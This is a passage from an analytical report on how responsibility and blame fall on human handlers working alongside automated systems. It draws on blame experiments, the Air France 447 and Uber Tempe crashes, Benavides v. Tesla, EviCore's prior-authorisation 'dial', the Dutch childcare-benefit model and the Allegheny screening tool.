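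These effects were small (*d* between 0.16 and 0.28), and neither was statistically significant when Ozer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,423 new participants. The experiments are therefore good evidence that following an algorithm does not protect a judge from blame, but only weak evidence that it increases the blame she receives.

In the second experiment, participants who trusted experts most blamed a judge who overruled the algorithm about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. Some participants thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up her duty to decide for herself, and they blamed her more for it. Ozer and colleagues warn that the statistical method behind this last finding can mistake a correlation for a cause.

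Judges may still behave as if the advice protected them. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suspects that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if things go wrong. If the survey experiments are right, the public won't blame judges any less.

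The label on the pharmacist's message is partly advice. Like the judge, she had the authority to ignore it, so people are unlikely to accept it as much of an excuse. But as far as participants knew, the judge in these stories chose freely and had all the time she needed, and nobody told them how many cases she had heard that day.

### Punishing people who delegate to a machine

The manager is in a different position, because he handed message sorting over to software. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) used real money to study how people treat someone who delegates a task. In a laboratory, 149 people at a German university each solved ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. For half, the delegate was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed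 to make as many errors as the people in the room.

One answer, picked at random, decided whether the other participant got a bonus. That participant could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and stated in advance what they would do for each possible outcome.

After a failure, participants gave an average of €1.30 to someone who had delegated to the algorithm and €0.85 to someone who had done the work themselves, a statistically significant difference. With a human delegate, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73, and the difference was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine makes it easier to avoid punishment than delegating to a person does. "Punishment" here means a smaller reward, because even people who failed received something on average.

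The data do not fully support this conclusion. Feier and colleagues tested the 45-cent gap and the 10-cent gap separately, but did not report whether one was significantly larger than the other. The standard errors implied by their published results suggest a *p*-value of about 0.2 for that comparison, so the difference could easily be chance. Participants also did not seem to expect lenient treatment. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, which is not a significant difference.

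Blaming the software doesn't always work outside the laboratory. The 2021 preprint of *Hiding Behind Machines*, which reports the same experiment, describes how Lufthansa's ticket prices jumped when its rival AirBerlin went bankrupt in 2017. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, but the public stayed angry and Germany's Federal Cartel Office investigated. Unlike the pharmacist's patient, though, Lufthansa's customers had no individual employee to blame.

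### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the human did. People blame the AI more if a person sets a harmless goal and the AI chooses a harmful way to reach it, but they blame the human more if she carries out the harmful act herself, even on an AI's instructions. Following a machine's advice does little to excuse her if she has the authority to overrule it. If a team has failed and nobody knows who made the mistake, people tend to blame the human more.

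Most of these points favor blaming the handler. The pharmacist renewed the prescription herself and could have overruled the label. The manager is more like the user who tells an AI to make money. He gave the router a reasonable goal, such as answering messages quickly, and the router decided where each message went. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, a user in that position got 45 points of blame and the AI got 78. The comparison is rough, because the AI in that story committed a crime and a router only misjudges a message. Still, it suggests that people may overlook the person who set the policy even when they think the routing went wrong.

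Participants who divide responsibility between two parties on a single slider can't answer that both are fully responsible, or that neither is. Rating each party on a separate scale allows both answers, so it is better suited to the refill case, where more than one person may be responsible.

Researchers also don't always measure the same thing. Nyilasy and colleagues asked about responsibility, Ozer and colleagues asked about blame, and Feier and colleagues measured money. These three measures need not go together.

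### How responsible people feel for their own decisions

Handlers also judge their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) put people in charge of a simulated delivery drone to see how a restricted choice affects their sense of responsibility. The final sample was 274 people, after exclusions under rules set in advance. Each participant watched ten short videos in which a drone in flight ran into trouble, such as bad weather. After the trouble began, the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all.

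A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving one, two, four or six available, depending on the group. In the first nine rounds, the right action was always among those available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure. They then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and the developer's on seven-point scales.

People with only one action felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another in how responsible they felt. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups, so people who felt less responsible did not shift that responsibility to the developer. Ratings of the AI differed only between people with one action and people with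 six.

Nobody in any group could have prevented the last crash, but people with several actions available felt more responsible than people with only one. Their feelings seem to have depended more on apparent choice than on actual control. Based on these results, the pharmacist would probably feel responsible for her mistake even if her quota left her no time to phone the patient.

The result has another possible explanation, though. People with only one available action made fewer mistakes in the first nine rounds because that action was the right one. They therefore saw fewer crashes, which may partly explain why they felt less responsible. The other three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so this explanation predicts the same pattern of results. An experiment that showed every group the same number of crashes could separate the two explanations.

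Faas and colleagues worry that designers might add choices that make no real difference, just to keep people feeling responsible. Participants in their own study could always reject every action, but doing so could not save the drone, and they did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. A case queue could similarly let a handler decline cases but put her behind on her quota each time she did. She would seldom use the option, but it may still make her feel responsible for every case she accepts and look responsible to others.

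Other evidence on how people judge themselves is mixed. Participants in a study by Nyilasy and colleagues took on more responsibility when they imagined working with an AI. But in an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp, described by Feier and colleagues, people divided money in teams, and their feelings of responsibility and guilt did not differ significantly between all-human teams and teams that included a machine. How people respond to an imagined mistake at a bank may not predict how they feel after a real decision.

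People also hold themselves somewhat less responsible than they hold others. In the last of the bank experiments, participants with an AI teammate rated their own responsibility at 56 points, but rated that of Jo, an employee in the same situation, at 64. If handlers resemble these participants, the pharmacist's colleagues will hold her more responsible than she holds herself, though the experiment doesn't show who is right.

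### Handing a moral decision to an AI

Policy setters may also feel less responsible once a machine makes the decisions. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments on this, with 5,639 people in total. Participants had to choose between donating a $5 mosquito net for one child and donating $7 worth of vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both donations reduce young children's risk of death. Hüholt and Szech paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

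Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both. Nobody who delegated would learn the result.

In the first experiment, most of the 800 participants were students. Seventeen percent handed the decision to the AI when they could, but only 6.75% handed it to another person. The second experiment used samples that matched the German and American populations on characteristics such as age and gender. In these samples, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person.

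When a decision had real rather than hypothetical consequences, people delegated it to an AI more often (about 30% versus 26%) but to a human less often (16% versus 21%). A wish to avoid responsibility could explain the increase for AI, because real decisions carry more responsibility. It does not easily explain the decrease for humans, which Hüholt and Szech had not expected.

People who delegated felt an average of 0.76 points less responsible on a five-point scale. The reduction was about a quarter of a point larger for those who delegated to an AI. This is only a correlation, and people who already cared less about the decision may have been more willing to delegate it.

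When Hüholt and Szech asked students in the first experiment why they had delegated, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over the responsibility. Among those who chose another person, 4% said that person would make a better decision, and 44% wanted to hand over the responsibility. Nobody had told the students how the AI worked or how well it decided, although their answers suggest they delegated to it because they thought it was good at the task.

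Hüholt and Szech suspect that people talk themselves into this belief. In the second experiment, participants who could delegate to the AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Participants who could delegate only to a person rated the AI the same in both cases. The difference is small (*d* = 0.17), but Hüholt and Szech assigned participants to the groups at random, so earlier opinions about AI are unlikely to explain it.

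Tontrup and Sprigman found something similar in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* when people's own money was at stake. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. If they were willing to spend more time on the experiment, they could involve ChatGPT in the payment, though its only task was to give the stranger a payment code. About 35% used it, and they gave away less money than the others. People with a more generous outlook used it more often, so the difference doesn't seem to come from selfish people choosing ChatGPT. This fits the idea that using it eased people's conscience.

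A manager who is considering buying a router faces this kind of choice, since either a senior nurse or software could decide which patients wait. These experiments suggest that many managers would be more comfortable with the software, would feel less responsible afterwards, and might overrate how well it works. Overrating the router is the most worrying of these for handlers, because a manager who thinks well of it has less reason to check its errors. But the participants made one quick decision about a few dollars, whereas an organisation usually chooses software over months, with advisers and a budget.

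Observers may not share the manager's comfort. Hüholt and Szech cite an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people rewarded others less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. Feier and colleagues later found signs that people treated those who delegated to a machine more leniently, but they studied failures, on a task at which people could imagine an algorithm failing.

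The donation experiments also had no equivalent of the handler, who must decide each case the router assigns. When participants gave the AI a decision, its choice took effect without anyone else having to act.

### Testing the effect of who assigns the case

None of these experiments varies who assigned the case while keeping the case, the handler and her mistake the same, so they can't show whether people would blame the pharmacist more if software rather than a supervisor had sent her the message. Tests of routers, such as the one by Alves and colleagues, can't show this either, because they measure errors and costs, not blame.

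A simple vignette experiment could answer the question. Every participant would read about a pharmacist who misses a symptom in her eighty-first message of the day. Half would read that a supervisor sent her the message, and half that software did. Participants would rate the pharmacist, the manager who set the quota, the vendor and whoever or whatever sent the message on separate scales. If the effect were as small as the weakest one Nyilasy and colleagues found, the experiment would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

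The same experiment could vary whether the pharmacist could have returned the message without a penalty, since the power to refuse seems to matter so much in the other studies. It could also vary whether participants learn about her workload. If blame falls sharply once people know that she had already handled eighty messages, the most useful protection for handlers may be a record of what the router sent them.

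A laboratory version could use real mistakes and real money. Some participants would check documents for errors while either a program or another participant controlled their queue. Anyone who lost money because of a missed error could deduct pay from the checker, from the person who set the workload, or from both. The checkers could also rate their own responsibility, as the drone operators did.

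How much people blame the person or program that sends the work would matter as much as how much they blame the handler. In the role-swap study, an AI got much less blame than a human for the same instruction. People might blame the pharmacist equally whether software or a supervisor sent her the message, but blame the software less than they would blame the supervisor. Using the software would then not increase the blame she gets, but she would be more likely to be the only one blamed.

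## Accident investigations where automation handed control to a person

Accident investigators study real mistakes, whereas the experiments used invented ones. Some of their most detailed reports concern machines that handed control back to a person. Such a handover is the simplest form of routing, because the task can only go to whoever is at the controls. The machine's design determines when the handover happens and what information the person receives.

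Elish based the idea of the moral crumple zone on such accidents. Her earliest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water, and the operators, who had no direct gauge of the water level, thought it was too high and shut off the emergency pumps. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures, and the press blamed human error in its headlines.

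### Why Air France 447's autopilot disconnected

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The main account is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge without specific instructions for the storm zone ahead.

Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and soon the automatic thrust control did too. The flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

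This handover resembles rejection learning, because the autopilot didn't compare its likely error with the pilots'. Regulators and designers had already made that judgment for every crew. They classed a total loss of airspeed readings as a "major" failure because they assumed pilots would diagnose it quickly and, where necessary, hold a suitable nose angle and thrust.

Experience gave little reason to assume that crews would recognize a loss of reliable airspeed and apply the official procedure. The BEA examined thirteen other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed while cruising. It found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure, and four crews did not identify the problem correctly.

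### What the pilots saw and heard

The aircraft's monitoring function, designed to react when several probes iced up, triggered the switch to alternate law. But the screen that lists faults never showed the pilots that the measured speeds disagreed. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led them to think the main danger was flying too fast, and a pilot who fears that may raise the nose.

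The copilot at the controls raised the nose enough to climb from 35,000 feet to about 38,000. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said "we've lost the speeds", then began reading out fault messages. The colleague noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, but the flying pilot lowered the nose only a little, not enough to stop climbing. Each pilot had a separate control stick, and neither could easily see what the other was doing with his.

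Several signals made the situation harder to understand. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning. The flight director, a pair of steering guidance bars on the display, disappeared and came back several times, and at some points it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it.

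The stall warning stopped just after the captain returned, although the plane was still deep in the stall. When the measured speed falls below 60 knots, the computers treat the wing-angle readings as invalid and can't give a warning without them. When the pilot at the controls later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

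### How much another crew would have changed

The BEA states that its investigations are "not intended to apportion blame or liability", but it presents strong evidence that the crew made serious mistakes. In a simulation of the first minute, if the pilot had done nothing, the plane would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in height. His speed display was wrong for 61 seconds at most. On the thirteen other flights, the longest continuous loss of speed readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, and every plane stayed within its safe limits.

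In 2003, two pilots flying for the Brazilian airline TAM also pulled the nose up after their probes froze. But they pushed it down sharply when the stall warnings sounded, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

So another crew would probably have saved Air France 447, but thirteen flights are too few to tell how probable that was. Even if one crew in five lost control in these conditions, thirteen flights in a row would avoid a crash about 5% of the time. The flights weren't a random sample either, since the BEA could only use those with crew reports and adequate recordings.

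The BEA asked whether a different crew would have responded in the same way. Crews commonly failed to use the airspeed procedure, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. But it was unusual for a crew to hold the nose up until the plane stalled.

Even the unusual mistake had causes outside the cockpit. Neither copilot had practised the airspeed procedure or manual flying at high altitude. Their simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed had included none of the many fault messages that the real failure produced. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace this type of probe, and the first aircraft received its new probes on 30 May 2009, the day before Air France 447 took off. The European regulator had reviewed the icing incidents and chosen not to make the replacement compulsory.

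The BEA set out its conclusions in a way that made all this easy to overlook. It listed six events that led to the crash, five of them failures by the crew, and put the explanations in a second list. Elish found that American news reports focused on the pilots. A CNN story didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem.

### The criminal case against Airbus and Air France

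All three pilots died in the crash, and the criminal case was against the two companies. According to a chronology from the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, a higher panel sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. Prosecutors appealed, and the new hearing ran from September to November 2025. On 21 May 2026, the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

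The two courts seem to have differed mainly about causation. The trial court accepted that the companies were imprudent but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. The appeal court held that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that made the crash possible.

The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus:

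- It did not provide an early message on the fault screen that explained where the failure came from.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It kept the loss of airspeed in the "major" category when it should have been in the more serious "hazardous" one.
- It was slow to pass on what it knew to airlines.

Air France was at fault because its training did not prepare crews for this situation and because it made too little use of reports from crews who had repeatedly encountered iced probes in 2008 and 2009.

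The court rejected Airbus's defence that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash. But it's debatable whether correcting each fault would have made a difference. The court said that a clear message would have allowed the crew to react properly, yet the copilots noticed within seconds that they had lost the airspeed readings and still did not use the procedure. The BEA's partial explanation is that they may not have understood that this was the whole problem, because a string of other messages made it look as though many things had failed.

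The finding about stall recovery has a similar weakness. Experts told the court that the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, but a recovery procedure only helps pilots who know they are stalling. The findings on training and incident reports seem stronger, because practice at high altitude could have helped the pilots recognise both the lost airspeed and the stall.

Those findings also apply most directly to routing. Nobody at Air France could have known which crew would lose its airspeed readings that night, but the airline had reports showing that the problem kept recurring, and the court held it responsible for not acting on them. A clinic with repeated reports of missed symptoms is in much the same position. Airbus's failure to pass on information has a parallel in Boeing's handling of the 737 MAX. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing defended a new subsystem by pointing to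 its record on a military plane, although the new version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and two fatal crashes followed.

The appeal court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). This overstates their causal role, since the pilot's own inputs put the plane into the stall. It is also hard to reconcile with the court's finding that the companies contributed indirectly. The French pilots' union, SNPL, took a more moderate position in *Crash du vol AF447*, saying that it was unacceptable to make the pilots alone bear the responsibility.

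The conviction may be overturned. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation on the legal questions and pointed out that the prosecutors' submissions had been in its favour. Air France is also appealing, and the case could continue for years (Newsday, 2026).

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

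The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report in November 2019. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software changed its classification of her several times, alternating among vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

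The software identified a collision risk 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The warning so sounded with only 0.2 seconds left, too late for any driver to respond. Elish notes that Uber's software also switched off the Volvo's built-in safety features, which might have stopped the car in time.

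The late warning does not excuse the driver, whose job was to watch the road whether or not the car warned her. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause.

But the NTSB also said that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and too little protection against the complacency that develops when automation usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it seldom checked the video that would have shown drivers looking away. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as factors.

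The criminal case focused much more narrowly on the driver. Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. In March 2019, before the NTSB had finished its work, county prosecutors said they saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

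### A Florida jury divides the fault

Civil courts can divide fault more finely. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo. A man was driving a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend.

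In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he admitted that he was not watching the road. The jury still did not accept that his mistake cleared Tesla, the manufacturer. Tesla had long told drivers that they remained responsible. In 2015, according to Elish, Elon Musk said that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel, but had to keep them on it and could not give up responsibility. Such warnings do not settle whether Tesla should have expected drivers to stop paying attention.

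The jury's percentages mainly determine how much of the compensation each side owes. They don't measure causation, since correcting either the driver's inattention or Autopilot's design might have prevented all of the harm.

### Testing Elish's reading

Elish is right about how the press treated Air France 447, and the Tempe case largely followed the pattern she expected. The driver had not been charged when she published her article in 2019. She predicted that crumple zones would form soon after a highly publicised accident, before the causes were known, and in Tempe the police chief's early view of Uber matched the prosecutors' eventual decision. The French case also fits her point about timing, since the court that blamed the companies ruled seventeen years after the crash.

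The operators fit her definition less well. She describes people with limited control, but the Air France pilots had more direct control than usual, because alternate law had removed the computer's limits on what they could do. Their best excuse was that they did not understand what was happening, so they met the control condition for moral responsibility better than the knowledge condition. The Tempe driver had a brake pedal and could have seen the woman by looking up, so her excuse is weaker on both counts. She was at fault, but only she faced criminal charges, although her employer had contributed to the crash.

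It is risky to infer who deserved blame from who went on trial, because the available defendants differed. In France the operators were dead, which left only the companies to try. In Arizona the driver survived, and prosecutors could charge her without having to prove a crime by a large company.

Famous accidents are also a poor guide to how often handovers fail. Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall, and the thirteen other airspeed failures, which all ended safely, received far less attention than the crash of Air France 447. Someone who studied only that crash might conclude that pilots can't cope with a sudden handover. The safe landings can mislead too, because they might suggest that the system worked when none of those crews had followed the procedure on which the safety case relied.

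## Case queues in health insurance, benefits and child protection

Most routers work in offices that decide thousands of similar cases. The harm is often a refused scan or a demand for money, which nobody investigates at the time as they would a crash. Even so, journalists, regulators and researchers have documented three such systems in some depth. One screens requests for medical treatment in the United States, one picked out Dutch parents for checks on their childcare benefits, and one scores reports of child abuse in Pennsylvania. The same four questions apply to each: who set the rule, what the handlers knew about it, what they could change, and who answered for the errors.

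### EviCore's dial

American insurers often pay for expensive treatment only if the doctor asks permission first, a process called prior authorisation. More than 100 insurers pass some of these decisions to EviCore, a subsidiary of the insurer Cigna, and its work covers about 100 million people. In October 2024, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of EviCore based on internal documents, corporate data and dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous.

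EviCore's software scores each request on its chance of approval, using the details the doctor's office entered. It can approve a request immediately but cannot deny one. Requests that score below a threshold go to nurses and doctors, who check them against EviCore's guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust the software to send more requests to these reviewers. Some insiders called this "the dial". In their example, the company could send them every request that scored below 75%, or raise the threshold and send every request below 95%.

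Denials can rise in this way without any reviewer becoming stricter. Suppose 1,000 requests come in, of which 600 score above 95%, 300 score between 75% and 95% (averaging 85%), and 100 score below 75% (averaging 50%). Suppose also that reviewers approve requests at the rates the scores predict.

| Threshold | Requests reviewed | Denials | Share of reviewed requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
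| 95% | 400 | 95 | 24% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The higher setting nearly doubles the denials, yet each reviewer denies a smaller share of the requests she sees. Anyone who judged the reviewers by their denial rates would think they had become more lenient. The 45 additional patients who were denied would know that a doctor had turned them down, but probably not that the software would have approved their requests at the lower setting.

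Some of those 45 denials may be right. Insurers point to studies in which 20% to 45% of some treatments were wasteful or ineffective, and a person may notice a problem that the software missed. If the 45 patients were better off without the procedures, the higher threshold would be the better policy. The former employees' account is troubling because the reasons they gave for changing the threshold have little to do with whether a patient needs a scan. They said EviCore raised it when it wasn't saving its clients enough to justify their contracts, sometimes without the clients' knowledge, and lowered it when doctors or employers complained about denials.

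EviCore also had a financial interest in the result. Some insurers pay it a flat fee, but under a "risk contract" EviCore takes on the cost of treatment. If an insurer usually spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or splits it with the insurer. It promised clients they would save $3 for every $1 they spent on its services, and its salespeople boasted of a 15% increase in denials.

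A Cigna spokesperson replied that EviCore used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and reduce paperwork, that doctors could appeal, and that the teams who develop the algorithms and negotiate the contracts work separately from the reviewers. EviCore also said it applied its guidelines the same way for every client. These statements are consistent with most of what the former employees described. Software that can only approve requests will speed up approvals at any setting, but the setting determines how many requests it approves. Keeping the teams apart may protect reviewers from pressure to deny care, but it also makes them less likely to know the setting.

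The published denial rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because EviCore specialises in costly procedures, where more refusals would be expected. It has turned down almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, since 2021, compared with about 7% in 2022 for Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans. The investigation has no figures for the direct test, which would compare denial rates before and after someone moved the dial.

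### EviCore's reviewers and the patients they turned down

Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancies, began reviewing requests for EviCore in 2018. Her supervisor expected at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes, and many requests were outside her specialty. She proposed changes to the guidelines in her own field, but EviCore rejected them. She quit after nine months. She could approve or deny each request, but she had no say over which requests she got, how long she had for each, or the standard she was supposed to apply.

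This is one person's account, and EviCore says its clinical staff are satisfied and tend to stay. But pace would probably matter to the company, because sending more requests to reviewers is cheap only if they work quickly. At 15 cases an hour, a reviewer needs just under seven hours for 100 requests and nearly 27 for 400.

In 2018, the federal agency that runs Medicare audited an insurer that used EviCore. The auditors found that EviCore had played a role in wrongly denying care to 30 patients because its cancer guidelines were out of date. EviCore then retrained its staff. This doesn't prove that the company blamed its reviewers, since they would need to learn any new guidelines. But retraining alone would be a poor remedy, because reviewers who followed the old guidelines had done what EviCore asked.

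Regulators have rarely imposed heavy penalties. Connecticut fined EviCore $16,000 in 2024 after finding more than 77 violations in 196 files. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that raising or lowering the number of manual reviews didn't appear to break any standard. He was more worried about paying a company based on how much it cut claims, since the law requires an objective evaluation of each request.

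Blame can also be hard to prove in court. In late 2021, a doctor in Ohio asked to examine the heart of Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old maintenance worker, with a catheter. EviCore refused twice, then approved a cheaper stress test. Cupp died of a cardiac arrest the day after that test. ProPublica consulted four cardiology experts. Three thought the catheter examination was appropriate, and one would have chosen the stress test. Nobody has shown what threshold EviCore's algorithm was using to send requests to human reviewers when Cupp's request came in.

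Cupp's daughter sued EviCore, the hospital, the doctor and her father's insurer. Her lawyer later dropped the insurer and EviCore, because a claim over an employer-funded health plan must go to federal court, where the case law favours insurers. That left the hospital and the doctor who had twice asked for the examination. Both deny wrongdoing. This isn't quite a moral crumple zone, because the doctor was never one of EviCore's handlers and may have made mistakes of his own. But the legal rules led her lawyer to drop the claim against the company that controlled the threshold.

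Prior authorisation has since become a bigger political issue. AcademyHealth (2026) reports that a bill with nearly 300 co-sponsors cleared committee in the House of Representatives by 42 votes to none. A law that dealt only with denials could still let companies choose how many requests a person reviews.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high-income families to 96% for some of the poorest. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount afterwards, so a family may have to return some of the money. In 2013, the tax authorities, who run the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model" to find incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, mainly from a report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and from parliamentary papers.

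The tax authorities developed the model by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model checked each new application against several dozen risk factors and added up points for each one that applied. Applications with low scores were approved automatically. Those with the highest scores went to an official for manual review, and the official received no information about why the score was high.

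The model used citizenship as one of its factors and gave higher scores to applicants who weren't Dutch. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship didn't make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because the model would score two otherwise identical applications differently if only one applicant was Dutch.

An official who knows that a file is suspicious, but not why, may keep looking until they find a problem. In these files, if a parent had forgotten to sign the contract with the childcare provider or had paid her share of the costs late, the tax authorities could reclaim everything she had received and stop all future payments. The reviewing official could also label her a fraudster, however minor the mistake.

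That last power makes the officials hard to describe as a crumple zone. They had no say over which files they got, and the lack of an explanation made a bad score harder to recognise. But an official could see when only a signature was missing. If he still called the parent a fraudster, he bears some responsibility for the label, even if he didn't write the rules on its consequences.

### Separating the model from the law

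Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. The main harms had several sources.

| What happened | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Non-Dutch applicants faced more checks | The model's use of citizenship |
| Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family | The procedure that the tax authorities attached to a high score |
| Families had to repay everything after a small mistake | Benefits law and the strict way the tax authorities applied it |
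| Families with large debts could not pay in instalments | Enforcement policy |
| Officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of Ghanaian nationality after an alert about 120 to 150 people | Officials' own database searches |
| Parents could not find out what they had done wrong | The tax authorities' refusal to explain their decisions |

Some of the worst effects came from the refusal of instalments, which had little to do with the model. If the tax authorities had labelled someone a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, they assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. She then had to pay the whole sum at once, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Parents with low incomes owed the most because they had received the largest benefits. Some families lost their homes.

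Roughly speaking, the model determined which families suffered, while law and policy determined how much. If the tax authorities had chosen the same number of files by lottery, foreign parents would have been no more likely to be selected than anyone else, but parents with a missing signature would still have faced ruinous bills. If the authorities had kept the model but asked families to return only what they had been overpaid, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but for many families it would have meant paperwork and a delayed payment.

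The model and the strict rules also reinforced each other. The model gave higher scores to applications that resembled ones officials had classed as incorrect, and officials working under strict rules would class more applications that way. The tax authorities also had to show that their new methods of detecting fraud recovered enough money from the people they accused to pay for themselves. Whoever set that condition gave the whole organisation a reason to treat mistakes as fraud.

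### Who answered for the Dutch scandal

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. In 2016 and 2017, four government advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. From 2017 at the latest, ministers and senior officials could hardly say that the risk was unforeseeable.

Official inquiries later examined different parts of the problem. In July 2020 the Data Protection Authority reported on the processing of nationality data, including how the model used it. A parliamentary committee investigated the government's fraud policy and concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The cabinet resigned the following month.

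The resignation of every minister at once placed accountability at the highest level, with people who controlled policy, but it did so collectively. It doesn't show who approved the citizenship factor, who decided that reviewers would get no reasons, or who set the €3,000 threshold. Amnesty International cites a November 2020 article by the journalist Jesse Frederik with a headline that translates as "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators". It also cites a newspaper report that prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authorities.

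That headline describes the problem of many hands. It isn't evidence of a responsibility gap, because people chose each rule in the table and several bodies had warned them about the results.

The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent whom the authorities had wrongly accused. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received money. Data-driven fraud profiling remains in dispute. On 8 May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination.

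### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on hundreds of items from public records, such as earlier contact with child welfare services and the criminal justice system. Allegheny County (2019) says the tool predicts whether a child will later go into foster care, and that a second version replaced the first in December 2018.

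In the first version, the screener saw a single score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of foster care was 18 or higher for any child in the case, she also saw a label marking an investigation as "mandatory". The word was misleading, because she could still close the case if a supervisor agreed. In effect, the label routed any proposal to close a high-scoring case to a supervisor.

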